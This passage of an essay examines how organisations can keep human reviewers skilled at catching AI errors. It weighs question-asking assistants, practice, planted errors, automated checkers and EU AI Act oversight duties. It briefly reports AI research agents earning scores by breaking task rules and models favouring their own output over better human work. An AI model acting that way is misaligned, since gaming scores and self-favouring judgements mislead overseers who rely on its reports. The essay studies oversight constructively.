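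People who have heard about an assistant's errors may also just become more suspicious. They would then reject or withhold judgement on more claims, including well-supported ones, without learning any rule. In signal detection terms, their threshold would move without any change in their sensitivity (d′). A fair test must therefore include many claims that people should accept, as well as claims that call for a rule nobody practised.

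People may learn only when they see an error and its correction, in which case telling them an error rate would teach them nothing. Trattner notes that warning people about an automated aid has protected them less than experiencing one of its failures. For that reason, of his predictions about which group will do better, he is least sure that a stated error rate will help. Seeing errors may not teach much either. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 42 papers and found that studying examples with mistakes was only slightly better than studying correct examples or solving problems (g = 0.136, a small fraction of a standard deviation).

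Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned little when they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. This looks like a problem for Trattner's theory. He answers that the theory requires an independent source, whereas the explanation in that study came from the AI itself. That limit is reasonable, but it means the theory doesn't cover most everyday use of chatbots.

### Feedback, and knowing which rule applies

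The requirement for correct feedback is hard to meet in code review. When the reviewer approves code that charges a customer twice, she may not hear about it for weeks, if at all. Until then, she counts the assistant's verdict as correct. Suppose again that 4 of its 20 verdicts are wrong, but she misses all four errors. She then believes it was right 20 times out of 20, and the formula puts the reliability she perceives in the assistant at 93 percent. She will check less, and nobody will correct her when she does check and reaches the wrong conclusion.

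Trattner's theory excludes practice without feedback, everyday oversight, and what happens to skills people already have. It therefore applies best to training that uses old changes with known faults and explanations written by someone who investigated them.

The model also assumes that each new claim is already matched to the right rule, and doesn't explain how people find that rule when the clues are ambiguous. One of Trattner's test claims is that a reading app helps adults learning a second language, though the app's only trial was in children. The same rule applies as for the sports drink, but the claim doesn't mention athletes or exercise. Trattner cites research showing that, without a prompt, people seldom notice that a rule they know applies to a new case.

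Code reviewers can also fail to recognize a familiar problem in a new setting. A reviewer who learned about lost replies from payment code may not think of them when a change resends an order to a warehouse, even though a lost reply could lead to the customer receiving two parcels. Check-requiring questions may not help much with this, because their answer options point out the features that could matter. If an option mentions a lost reply, the reviewer doesn't have to think of it herself.

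Trattner suggests mixing practice on several rules, which helps people learn which one applies. Some of the junior reviewer's training changes should resend a payment or an order, some should resend a harmless request such as looking up an exchange rate, and some should have a different fault. She should also review some of them without a list of options.

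## What these designs cost in time, accuracy and willingness to use them

Even if an assistant's questions preserve a reviewer's skill, they take time and can make her reject sound work. If she dislikes them enough, she will switch to an assistant that simply answers. The fourth premise of the case for assistants that ask questions is that the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

### Minutes and seconds

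Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, timed people writing with a chatbot that answers every request with Socratic questions. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made harder to use, including the Socratic one.

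A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the questions added 2.96 minutes. A similar delay on every code change would take up a quarter of the reviewer's week.

In return, people remembered more of what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored about 0.78 with the questioning chatbot and 0.38 with the ordinary one. But people could write a text this short unaided, and when they did, they scored 0.88 and took less time than with any of the six difficult chatbots. Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs, so it's unclear whether the questions improved them. Remembering a paragraph is also a very different skill from finding faults in one.

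Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can have much smaller drawbacks. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for sick aliens, each with its own list of rules linking symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes, about half of them with two countdown timers on the screen.

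| | Time per alien | Average score | Copied the AI when its advice was second-best or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice at once | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No timers, own decision first | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice at once | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Timers, own decision first | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

The best medicine scored 1 point and the second-best 0.5. Without timers, the differences between getting advice at once and deciding first could be due to chance. With timers, deciding first took a third longer and made people copy bad advice less often, but it didn't significantly raise their scores. At these average speeds, someone who got advice at once would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while someone who decided first would treat about 22 aliens and earn about 17 points.

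Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens to the cases people don't reach. Waiting may harm a patient in a crowded emergency room, but most code changes can wait until tomorrow. If a double charge goes through unchecked, customers will notice it before anyone can reverse it.

Hurrying may also become a habit. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timers kept much the same pace once the timers were off. A reviewer might likewise keep skimming after a deadline has passed.

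### Good advice turned down

A design that makes people doubt wrong advice can make them doubt right advice too. In the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing made people follow slightly less of the AI's right advice. Because the AI was usually right, this roughly offset the benefit of following less of its wrong advice. Across all meals, people got the whole swap right 33 percent of the time with forcing and 35 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

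The loss can be much larger. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, hiding the prediction and showing only one-sided evidence more than doubled the share of correct answers that people rejected.

### How people rated the designs

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to rate each design on a five-point scale.

| Statement | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
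| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Of the differences between the forcing designs and showing advice immediately, only the one in complexity was statistically significant. But across the experiment, people handled the AI's wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it protects people from the AI's mistakes.

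The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice will trust it less and be less keen to use it again, whatever the design. The averages suggest that most people only slightly minded being made to think, and still preferred that to having no AI.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing but were less willing to use it. They rated their willingness to use it at 3.44, compared with 3.75 for immediate advice. The other participants' ratings were 3.86 and 3.73, a difference that could be due to chance. If a company lets its staff choose, the people whom forcing helps most may therefore choose not to use it.

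All six difficult chatbots in Chen and Gero's study raised participants' workload and frustration. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long, and a participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". The chatbot that asked questions helped a participant who wanted to think the topic through, but it frustrated another who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it. Frustration rose least when people had to write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied, but this was also the only design that didn't clearly help them remember what they had written. Similarly, deciding first taught people little about nutrition.

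People seem to welcome questions that help the assistant serve them more than questions that hand the work back to them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered questions about their preferences were more satisfied with the assistant than those who weren't asked (5.3 compared with 4.9 out of 7). Only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort. But those who answered also felt less need to double-check the assistant's plans, and they accepted more of the faulty ones. An AI company that picks features by user satisfaction would therefore choose questions that make people check less.

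### Leaving for an assistant that answers

Participants in these experiments had to use the design the researchers gave them. At work, people can usually open another browser tab and use an assistant that just answers. Even in the pilots of Shen and Tamkin's coding trial, many people used AI against the rules.

People can also keep using the tool but get around the requirement. To meet the 20-word minimum, one of Chen and Gero's participants padded requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text. A reviewer who must type a reason before approving a change could do the same.

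AI companies have so far let users choose whether to use these designs. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes, all adjusted to the student's level. It runs on written instructions to the model, and OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. If a student asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the student can switch the mode off mid-conversation and get the answer.

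OpenAI now pushes teenagers harder to use study mode. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced reminders that steer them towards the mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework. Teenagers or their parents can also set study hours, when the mode is on by default.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two modes that Anthropic describes as designed to foster understanding. Learning mode leaves small pieces of code for the user to write, and Explanatory mode explains the agent's choices as it works. Google added a similar option, Guided Learning, to its Gemini chatbot in 2025. These modes are for people who want to learn, so a supervisor with changes to approve has little reason to turn them on.

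It is hard to tell how well these designs work. OpenAI launched study mode without data on its effect. In August 2026, it reported "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of such tools, but gave no numbers and didn't say how many people use the mode. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, so OpenAI could turn study mode on by default for a random group of consenting students and compare their later exam results with those of other students. It could also report how many students switch the mode off when they get stuck and a finished answer is most tempting.

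### What an extra caught error costs

Some invented figures show how a company might weigh these costs. Suppose that questions add 40 seconds to each of the 200 changes the reviewer checks every week, and that she catches seven of the ten faulty changes instead of five. The questions take 2 hours and 13 minutes a week, or about 67 minutes for each extra error caught.

Now suppose the 40 riskiest changes contain six of the ten errors, and the assistant asks questions only about those 40 changes. If the questions work equally well on every change, she catches 1.2 more errors a week for 27 minutes of work.

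| Changes with questions | Extra time per week | Extra errors caught | Time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 h 13 min | 2 | 67 min |
| The 40 riskiest | 27 min | 1.2 | 22 min |
| The other 160 | 1 h 47 min | 0.8 | 133 min |

Catching an extra error takes six times as long among the other 160 changes as among the riskiest 40. It could still be worth catching, since refunding a wave of double charges would take longer than 133 minutes. But the company might find more errors by spending that time on better tests.

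The results depend heavily on each question taking 40 seconds. If each took three minutes, as in Chen and Gero's writing task, catching one extra error would take five hours with questions on every change and 100 minutes with questions on the 40 riskiest changes.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, judged partly by how uncertain the AI is. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where people got the AI's advice immediately on some puzzles, after making their own decision on others, and not at all on the rest. Under time pressure, those who tended to copy the AI scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when its advice came first and 70 percent when they had to decide first. On easy puzzles, deciding first only slowed them down. This was an exploratory analysis of a few dozen people,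 so the size of the gain is uncertain.

An AI assistant's uncertainty is a poor way to choose which cases a person reviews for oversight. An assistant with high confidence that a payment change is safe wouldn't flag it for review, even if the change would charge customers twice. A fixed rule, such as requiring review of every change to payment code, would cover that change regardless of the assistant's confidence.

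Asking questions about only some items may also make people less careful with the rest. Without time pressure, people who got the AI's advice immediately on only some puzzles copied its bad advice more often than people who got it immediately on all of them. The effect didn't appear under time pressure. If it occurs in code review, the reviewer might rely more on the assistant's summaries for the 160 changes without questions, and catch fewer of the four errors in those changes than before.

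### What the sum leaves out

The table leaves out false alarms, which are sound changes that the reviewer sends back. In the meal experiment, the loss of good advice was roughly five percentage points. If questions on all 200 changes raised the share of sound changes sent back by five points, the reviewer would send back nine or ten more changes a week. At a quarter of an hour each, these would take as long as the questions.

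It also assumes that she has 2 hours and 13 minutes to spare. If she doesn't, and still spends 12 minutes reading each change, she will run out of time with about ten changes left. If she approves those unread, the gain falls from 2 errors to about 1.6.

The largest benefit this estimate leaves out is the skill the questions might preserve. Suppose that without them she would catch only four of the ten errors by next year. If the questions prevented that decline and she still caught seven with them, they would account for three errors a week instead of two, and the time spent per extra error caught would fall from 67 minutes to 44. But no experiment has shown that questions preserve an expert's skill, so a company can't yet count on this saving.

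Fatigue could make the questions less effective. A reviewer who gets a question on every change answers about 10,000 a year, or 2,000 if the assistant asks only about the riskiest 40 changes each week. Chen and Gero's participants used each chatbot for one paragraph, and people in the meal experiment used each design for 13 meals, so neither study shows how people respond after a thousand questions. If the reviewer began answering by rote and caught only one extra error a week, catching that error would take 133 minutes of answering questions.

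### Who pays and who should decide

The reviewer does the extra work, while the benefits go to the customers who aren't charged twice and to the company that doesn't have to refund them. With 40 seconds of questions on each change, she gets through about 190 changes a week instead of 200, so a manager who counts changes will see her as 5 percent slower. Anthropic warns that deadlines and pressure from employers may lead junior developers to finish tasks as fast as possible at the expense of their skills. An optional learning mode won't change that if using it makes them look slow. A company that wants its reviewers to answer questions therefore has to give them the time, and it may be reluctant to pay now for skill it won't need for years.

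People also disagree about whether anyone should impose such questions on adults. A person who asks for an answer usually knows what she wants it for. She may already understand the subject or not care to learn it, since nobody can keep up every skill. If she is choosing a lock for her own front door, she also bears the consequences of a bad answer. An AI company that makes her answer questions first is deciding how she should spend her effort, and it knows much less about her life than she does.

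Because people can misjudge how help affects them, as the students in Turkey did, they should be told about the effect and then allowed to choose. The chess students are a harder case because they knowingly overused the help. They might have welcomed a way to limit their use in advance. Study hours provide one when teenagers set the hours themselves, and adults could use the same feature without anyone overruling them.

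The argument for free choice is much weaker for supervisors. The customers who would pay twice have no say in how the reviewer works. If her employer makes her answer a question before she approves payment code, it does so to protect those customers, whether or not it is good for her. This is no more paternalistic than a bank requiring two signatures on a large transfer.

That reply justifies only measures that work, and no trial has yet shown that questions help professionals catch more faults in real work. It also gives the employer more right to expect good results from a reviewer than to dictate her methods. If a senior reviewer catches as many planted errors in her own way as her colleagues do with questions, the employer has little reason to make her answer them.

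### When the price is worth paying

The fourth premise is false as a general rule for everyday tasks in which people bear the consequences themselves. Questions can double the time a short task takes, and many people just want the task done, so a mode they can switch on is enough.

The premise is most convincing for training. Junior reviewers work on practice cases to learn, so working slowly matters less, and the school experiment in Turkey suggests that hints can avoid the harm of ready-made answers. But the employer should compare practice with an AI that asks questions to practice without AI, which was quicker and better for memory in Chen and Gero's study.

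In high-volume review, asking questions about every case is hard to justify. Most of the time is spent on sound work, and even a small rise in false alarms can take up as much time as the questions. Questions are easier to justify for a few kinds of change where a missed fault would hurt other people, such as changes to payments or access rights. A question that prompts the reviewer to run a test could be worth the time if it prevents one week of disruption. Since nobody has measured the gain, a company should test this with planted errors before requiring it.

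In an emergency, whether to hold back the AI's advice depends on which does more harm, a delay or a wrong decision. If the AI is usually right and seconds matter, staff should see its advice at once, and practise deciding without it when no patient is waiting.

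## How much skill to keep, and other ways of keeping it

A company can keep reviewers skilled by giving them assistants that ask questions, but it can also make them practise, as airlines and nuclear plants do with their staff. Before it pays for either, it should work out how much skill it still needs, because AI systems now check work as well as produce it. The first premise of the case for assistants that ask questions is that catching AI errors depends on people's skill at evaluating work. If machines can catch the errors on their own, that premise is false and losing the skill matters much less.

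### Checking the statement instead of the proof

In mathematics, people can already hand nearly all the checking to a computer. People or AI systems write a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, and a small core of the program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to read the proof, even if it runs to thousands of pages. A person only has to confirm that the proved statement is the intended one and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

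Getting the requirement right takes some skill too. Suppose someone wants proof that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. They should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Engineers can prove facts about software in the same way, for example that no order ever leads to two charges. The proof needs a description of how the payment provider behaves. If that description treats every timeout as a failed payment, the computer will accept the proof even if some customers are charged twice. (The company's tests contain the same mistake.) Someone who knows about lost replies has to read the description, but only once, whereas there are 200 changes to check every week. Formal proof can therefore save a lot of skilled checking, but few companies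 have such descriptions because experts have to write them.

### When checking takes judgement

No computer can prove that a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models choose the better of two model-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of these pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent.

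Random guessing would score 50 percent, and each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model's score may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure has its own weakness, because researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and without the filter for confidence. On a typical pair of proposals, one expert's opinion predicted another's barely better than a coin flip. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

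The researchers' preferences are also only opinions, so a model that disagrees with them could be right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by having models design experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, a separate AI agent run them, and a program score the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each task (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached the same score with less than half the computing time.

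AI has overtaken experts on some research with a quick, reliable score, but still trails them on research that people have to judge by reading. The comparison is loose, because designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks because they were easy to verify, but still had an AI auditor look for submissions that had earned their score by breaking the rules, and then confirmed every flagged case by hand. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) adds that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

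An AI checker has a threshold, just as a human reviewer does. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it flagged 5.4 percent of the unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. With an aggressive prompt, it flagged 55.6 percent of the unsound ones, but also about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is an old model and newer ones may do much better, but a company should still count an AI checker's false alarms before relying on it. It should also not let a model check its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models tested by the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work.

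Code review falls between checking a formal proof and judging a research proposal, because tests settle some questions about payment code but not all of them. A second AI checker can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each checker misses one fault in six, the rate at which Claude Fable 5 missed flawed maths solutions in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in 36. But if both assume that a timeout means the customer hasn't paid, both will approve code that charges the customer twice.

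The first premise is therefore weak where people can state in advance exactly what correct work looks like. It still holds for most code review and research, but the range of work it covers is shrinking.

### AI that helps people judge

People can also use AI to judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early test, using questions that neither the participants nor the AI could answer reliably. Experts could answer them, so the researchers could compare the results with known answers. Participants who discussed the questions with the unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

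Later work gave people more structured help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. Judges who followed the debate got 88 percent right, against 60 percent for those given only the question. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

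These experiments are good evidence that help can extend what a person is able to judge. But they measured judgement while the help was there, and they took the person's own skill as given, as Gan and Gan point out about Bowman and colleagues. Debate still needs a judge who can recognise the better argument.

A harder objection is that some AI output will exceed anyone's ability to judge, even with help. No amount of reviewing practice would be enough for such output, and Gan and Gan exclude it from their analysis. But that is no reason to let the skill go for work that people can still judge, which includes the payment change and most of the other changes in the queue. Where nobody can judge the output, a company needs a procedure it can trust without following every step, as mathematicians have with proof assistants. If it has no such procedure, it would do better to limit what the AI may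 do than to train more reviewers.

### How a better checker can weaken its backup

Suppose the company buys an excellent automated checker and keeps its reviewers as a backup for when the checker breaks down. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to work out how skilled those reviewers will be when the company needs them.

Gan and Gan treat error detection as adding up evidence from simple checks that anyone could make, the reviewers' expertise and the automated checker. They measure each contribution as a squared d′, because the squares add up under their assumptions. In one of their invented organisations, the simple checks contribute 0.25, expertise 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is about 3, and the organisation catches 91 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Without the checker, the total is 2.71 and the organisation catches half of errors at the same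 false-alarm rate.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. In the simulation, raising expertise from its lowest value (0.48) to its highest (5.12) would increase detection from 53 to 87 percent with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent with the best. Reviewers get less done when they practise by hand, and the loss is the same with either checker. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore has little reason to accept that loss, and its reviewers' expertise fades.

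The table shows the simulation's results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. "Practice kept" is the share of routine work that the organisation reserves for practice.

| Automated checker | Practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
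| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps a little training but no practice. When the checker first fails, its reviewers do only slightly better than people with no training for the task, who would catch about 13 percent of errors. The reviewers mostly recover, because retraining starts at once, but in the meantime they let through errors that the other organisations would have caught.

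The managers in the simulation foresee the loss of skill and pay for all the harm that errors cause. The best checker is still worth buying because, over the long run, the organisation that has it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other.

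An organisation that can't accept this could set a minimum, such as catching at least half of errors whenever the checker is down. Meeting it adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker (from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, in the model's units). That is still well below the 1.203 that the organisation with the middle checker pays. So nothing in the model favours buying a worse checker to preserve people's skill. An organisation can buy the best one and spend part of the saving on practice.

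An organisation may not want to keep expertise if other people bear most of the harm. In the simulation, an organisation that pays for only 30 percent of the damage keeps so little expertise that, with the middle checker, it catches 23 percent of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 50 percent. The people harmed here are in much the same position as the customers who pay twice.

A company can also get through a breakdown by reviewing more strictly. If the reviewers with the best checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent. The code reviewer would then send back 38 sound changes a week instead of nine or ten, which a company might tolerate for two weeks.

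The results assume that errors are ordinary mistakes of one known kind, that they are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that nobody times them to coincide with a breakdown. They also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that reviewers use its evidence fully without deferring to it. Another assumption is that the reviewers and the checker contribute independent evidence, although in reality both may rely on the same wrong document. If the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3 percent, a better checker can sometimes make skill more valuable instead of less, but only while the detection rate is below one half.

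The numbers are invented too, and no study has shown that organisations behave this way. Gan and Gan suggest giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing the teams without it. The model also fits the double charge badly, because the assistant that misses it hasn't visibly broken down. A company would have to test the checker itself on new cases with known answers to find such failures.

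### How large a reserve to hold

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails. But training takes time to work, and the skill they already have keeps fading until it does. Gan and Gan turn this into a rule:

skill to hold = skill required ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods before training counts − 1)

Suppose reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training starts to help only four periods after the breakdown begins. Until then, the company has to make its decisions, at the start and in the next three periods, with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly the required amount, 1, its skill will fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. To have 1 at the last of these decisions, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, which falls to 1.23, 1.11 and finally 1.

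The extra 37 percent is smaller than it sounds because it is measured in the model's squared units. To catch half of errors throughout, the company needs reviewers who can catch about 60 percent when the checker fails. If they can catch only half at that point, they will catch only about 41 percent by the fourth decision.

Slower training calls for a larger reserve. If training took eight periods to have an effect, the company would need to hold about 2.1 times the requirement. It would need less if the breakdown was sure to end sooner, if trained people were already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the breakdown kept the reviewers in practice. A company that can hold back all payment changes until the checker works again may not need a reserve at all, but a hospital can't delay patient care in the same way.

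### Practising without the assistant

Regular unaided work is the most obvious way to keep the skill. The assistant could stay silent on some randomly chosen changes until the reviewer has given her verdict. She would then practise working out what to ask, which a questioning assistant partly does for her. The hard part of catching the double charge is thinking to ask what happens if the provider's reply gets lost.

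The best evidence for regular practice comes from pilots. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. The study is observational, so it can't establish that practice caused the difference. It also concerns control of an aircraft, which Casner and colleagues found pilots retain better than the mental skills of flying. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether regular practice preserves skill either, because both groups of doctors had kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, yet unaided detection fell among the Polish doctors and detection did not fall among the Japanese doctors.

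Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Each year, every operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are about to fly.

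Such rules are easy to enforce, but they measure hours and landings rather than skill. Three landings don't maintain a pilot's ability to navigate by radio beacon, which had declined among the pilots Casner studied. An operator's hours can also include whole shifts spent watching a plant run itself, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. The annual test is the better part of the reactor rules because it can show whether practice is maintaining operators' skills.

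Encouraging people to practise a skill achieves less if nobody measures whether they do. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 government auditors found the agency poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. A software company that tells its staff to "stay hands-on" will have the same problem unless it records who reviews what without AI help.

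### Simulated and planted errors

Ordinary work may not include the faults that matter most. A reviewer could go two years without seeing a lost reply, and her unaided reviews would do little to help her remember that fault. Simulation lets people practise rare events on purpose. Code reviewers can practise on an old change with a known fault, which requires no special equipment. The company can also add a copy of the payment provider that accepts a payment and then stops responding.

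A meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which Gan and Gan cite, found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Because this evidence is about learning a skill, it doesn't show whether a yearly simulation would maintain the skill in someone who otherwise reads summaries. That may depend on the task.

Seeding errors puts rare faults into a reviewer's ordinary queue without telling the reviewer which ones are tests. Airport security officers practice this way at finding things that almost never turn up. They get immediate feedback, which code reviewers rarely get, and they have a reason to keep looking. In the letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped people find more of the ordinary targets, but only within the same session. Nobody has shown that planted errors preserve a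 skill over years.

The company has to remove each planted error before it reaches customers, even if the reviewer approves the change. It also has to vary the errors. One week the error could be a resent payment, the next a resent parcel, and after that something unrelated to retries. If the company explains every error the reviewer misses, she also learns from her mistakes.

| Method | Best evidence that it keeps or builds skill | What it may leave out |
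|---|---|---|
| Assistant that asks questions | Students given hints did about as well later as those without AI | Thinking of the question |
| Regular unaided work | Pilots who have flown recently fly better by hand | Faults that rarely come up |
| Simulation | Medical trainees learn specific skills better | Faults nobody has imagined |
| Planted errors | People find more ordinary targets in the same session | Kinds of error nobody plants |
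| Minimum practice rules | None for the rules themselves | Skills the rule doesn't count |

None of these methods has passed the most important test, which would be to follow experienced people who supervise AI and measure their unaided checking over several years. Regular unaided work has the strongest case because it is closest to the skill itself, the pilot study supports it, and it doesn't depend on anyone writing good questions.

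### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, which can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, but not ordinary code review.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, spot when it goes wrong and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. The organisation that uses the system must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A 2026 amendment left the wording of this second duty unchanged, as the consolidated text in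 Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

These duties don't apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, such as exams and hiring. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028.

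Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had only heard a warning did not notice the first time the aid failed to raise an alarm. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does too little about the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them. A reviewer with 12 minutes per change would be short of time even if she knew about the bias. Fischer and colleagues (2025) offer their untested list of questions as one way to support the oversight that the Act requires.

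The duty to assign competent people has more substance, but it doesn't specify how they should stay competent. Regular tests without the AI would at least show whether they are still competent. Organisations have until the end of 2027 to try such tests.

### A year of combined practice

Gan and Gan suggest that a checking team could borrow three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, regular tests on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The company can plant errors in the unaided work to test the checkers, so it doesn't have to pay for the work and the tests separately.

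Suppose the assistant stays silent on ten changes a week until the reviewer has recorded her verdict. Eight are ordinary changes and two are extra ones with planted faults. If an unaided review takes 20 minutes instead of 12, the ordinary changes cost her another 64 minutes and the planted ones 40, for a total of 1 hour and 44 minutes a week. That is less than the 2 hours and 13 minutes it would take to answer questions on all 200 changes. If the assistant also asks questions about the 40 riskiest changes, the combined total is 2 hours and 11 minutes. (The times are invented, but a company could measure its own within a month.)

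In a working year of 50 weeks, she would judge 100 planted faults and 400 ordinary changes without help. Nearly all of the ordinary changes are sound, so the company can estimate her false-alarm rate as well as her hit rate. A test of that size measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.16. If she caught half of the faults one year and a third the next, the fall would be just large enough to distinguish from chance variation. A team of ten could pool its results and detect a fall from 50 to about 45 percent of faults caught.

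The junior reviewer needs a different plan for the year. If she has never heard of lost replies, planting faults of that kind will mostly show that she misses them. She should join the unaided rota only after her training on old changes has taught her to find familiar faults by herself.

The company should also run its automated checker on the planted faults. If the checker catches every resent payment and the reviewers catch half, the company can safely have reviewers practise less on resent payments and more on the faults the checker misses. It would still want somebody who understands payments for when the checker is down, unless it is willing to stop releasing payment code until the checker is back.

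Ten changes a week is only a starting point, since nobody knows how much practice a reviewer needs. The company can try seven if the team's scores hold steady for a year. If the scores fall, it should try fifteen and look at which faults people have stopped finding.
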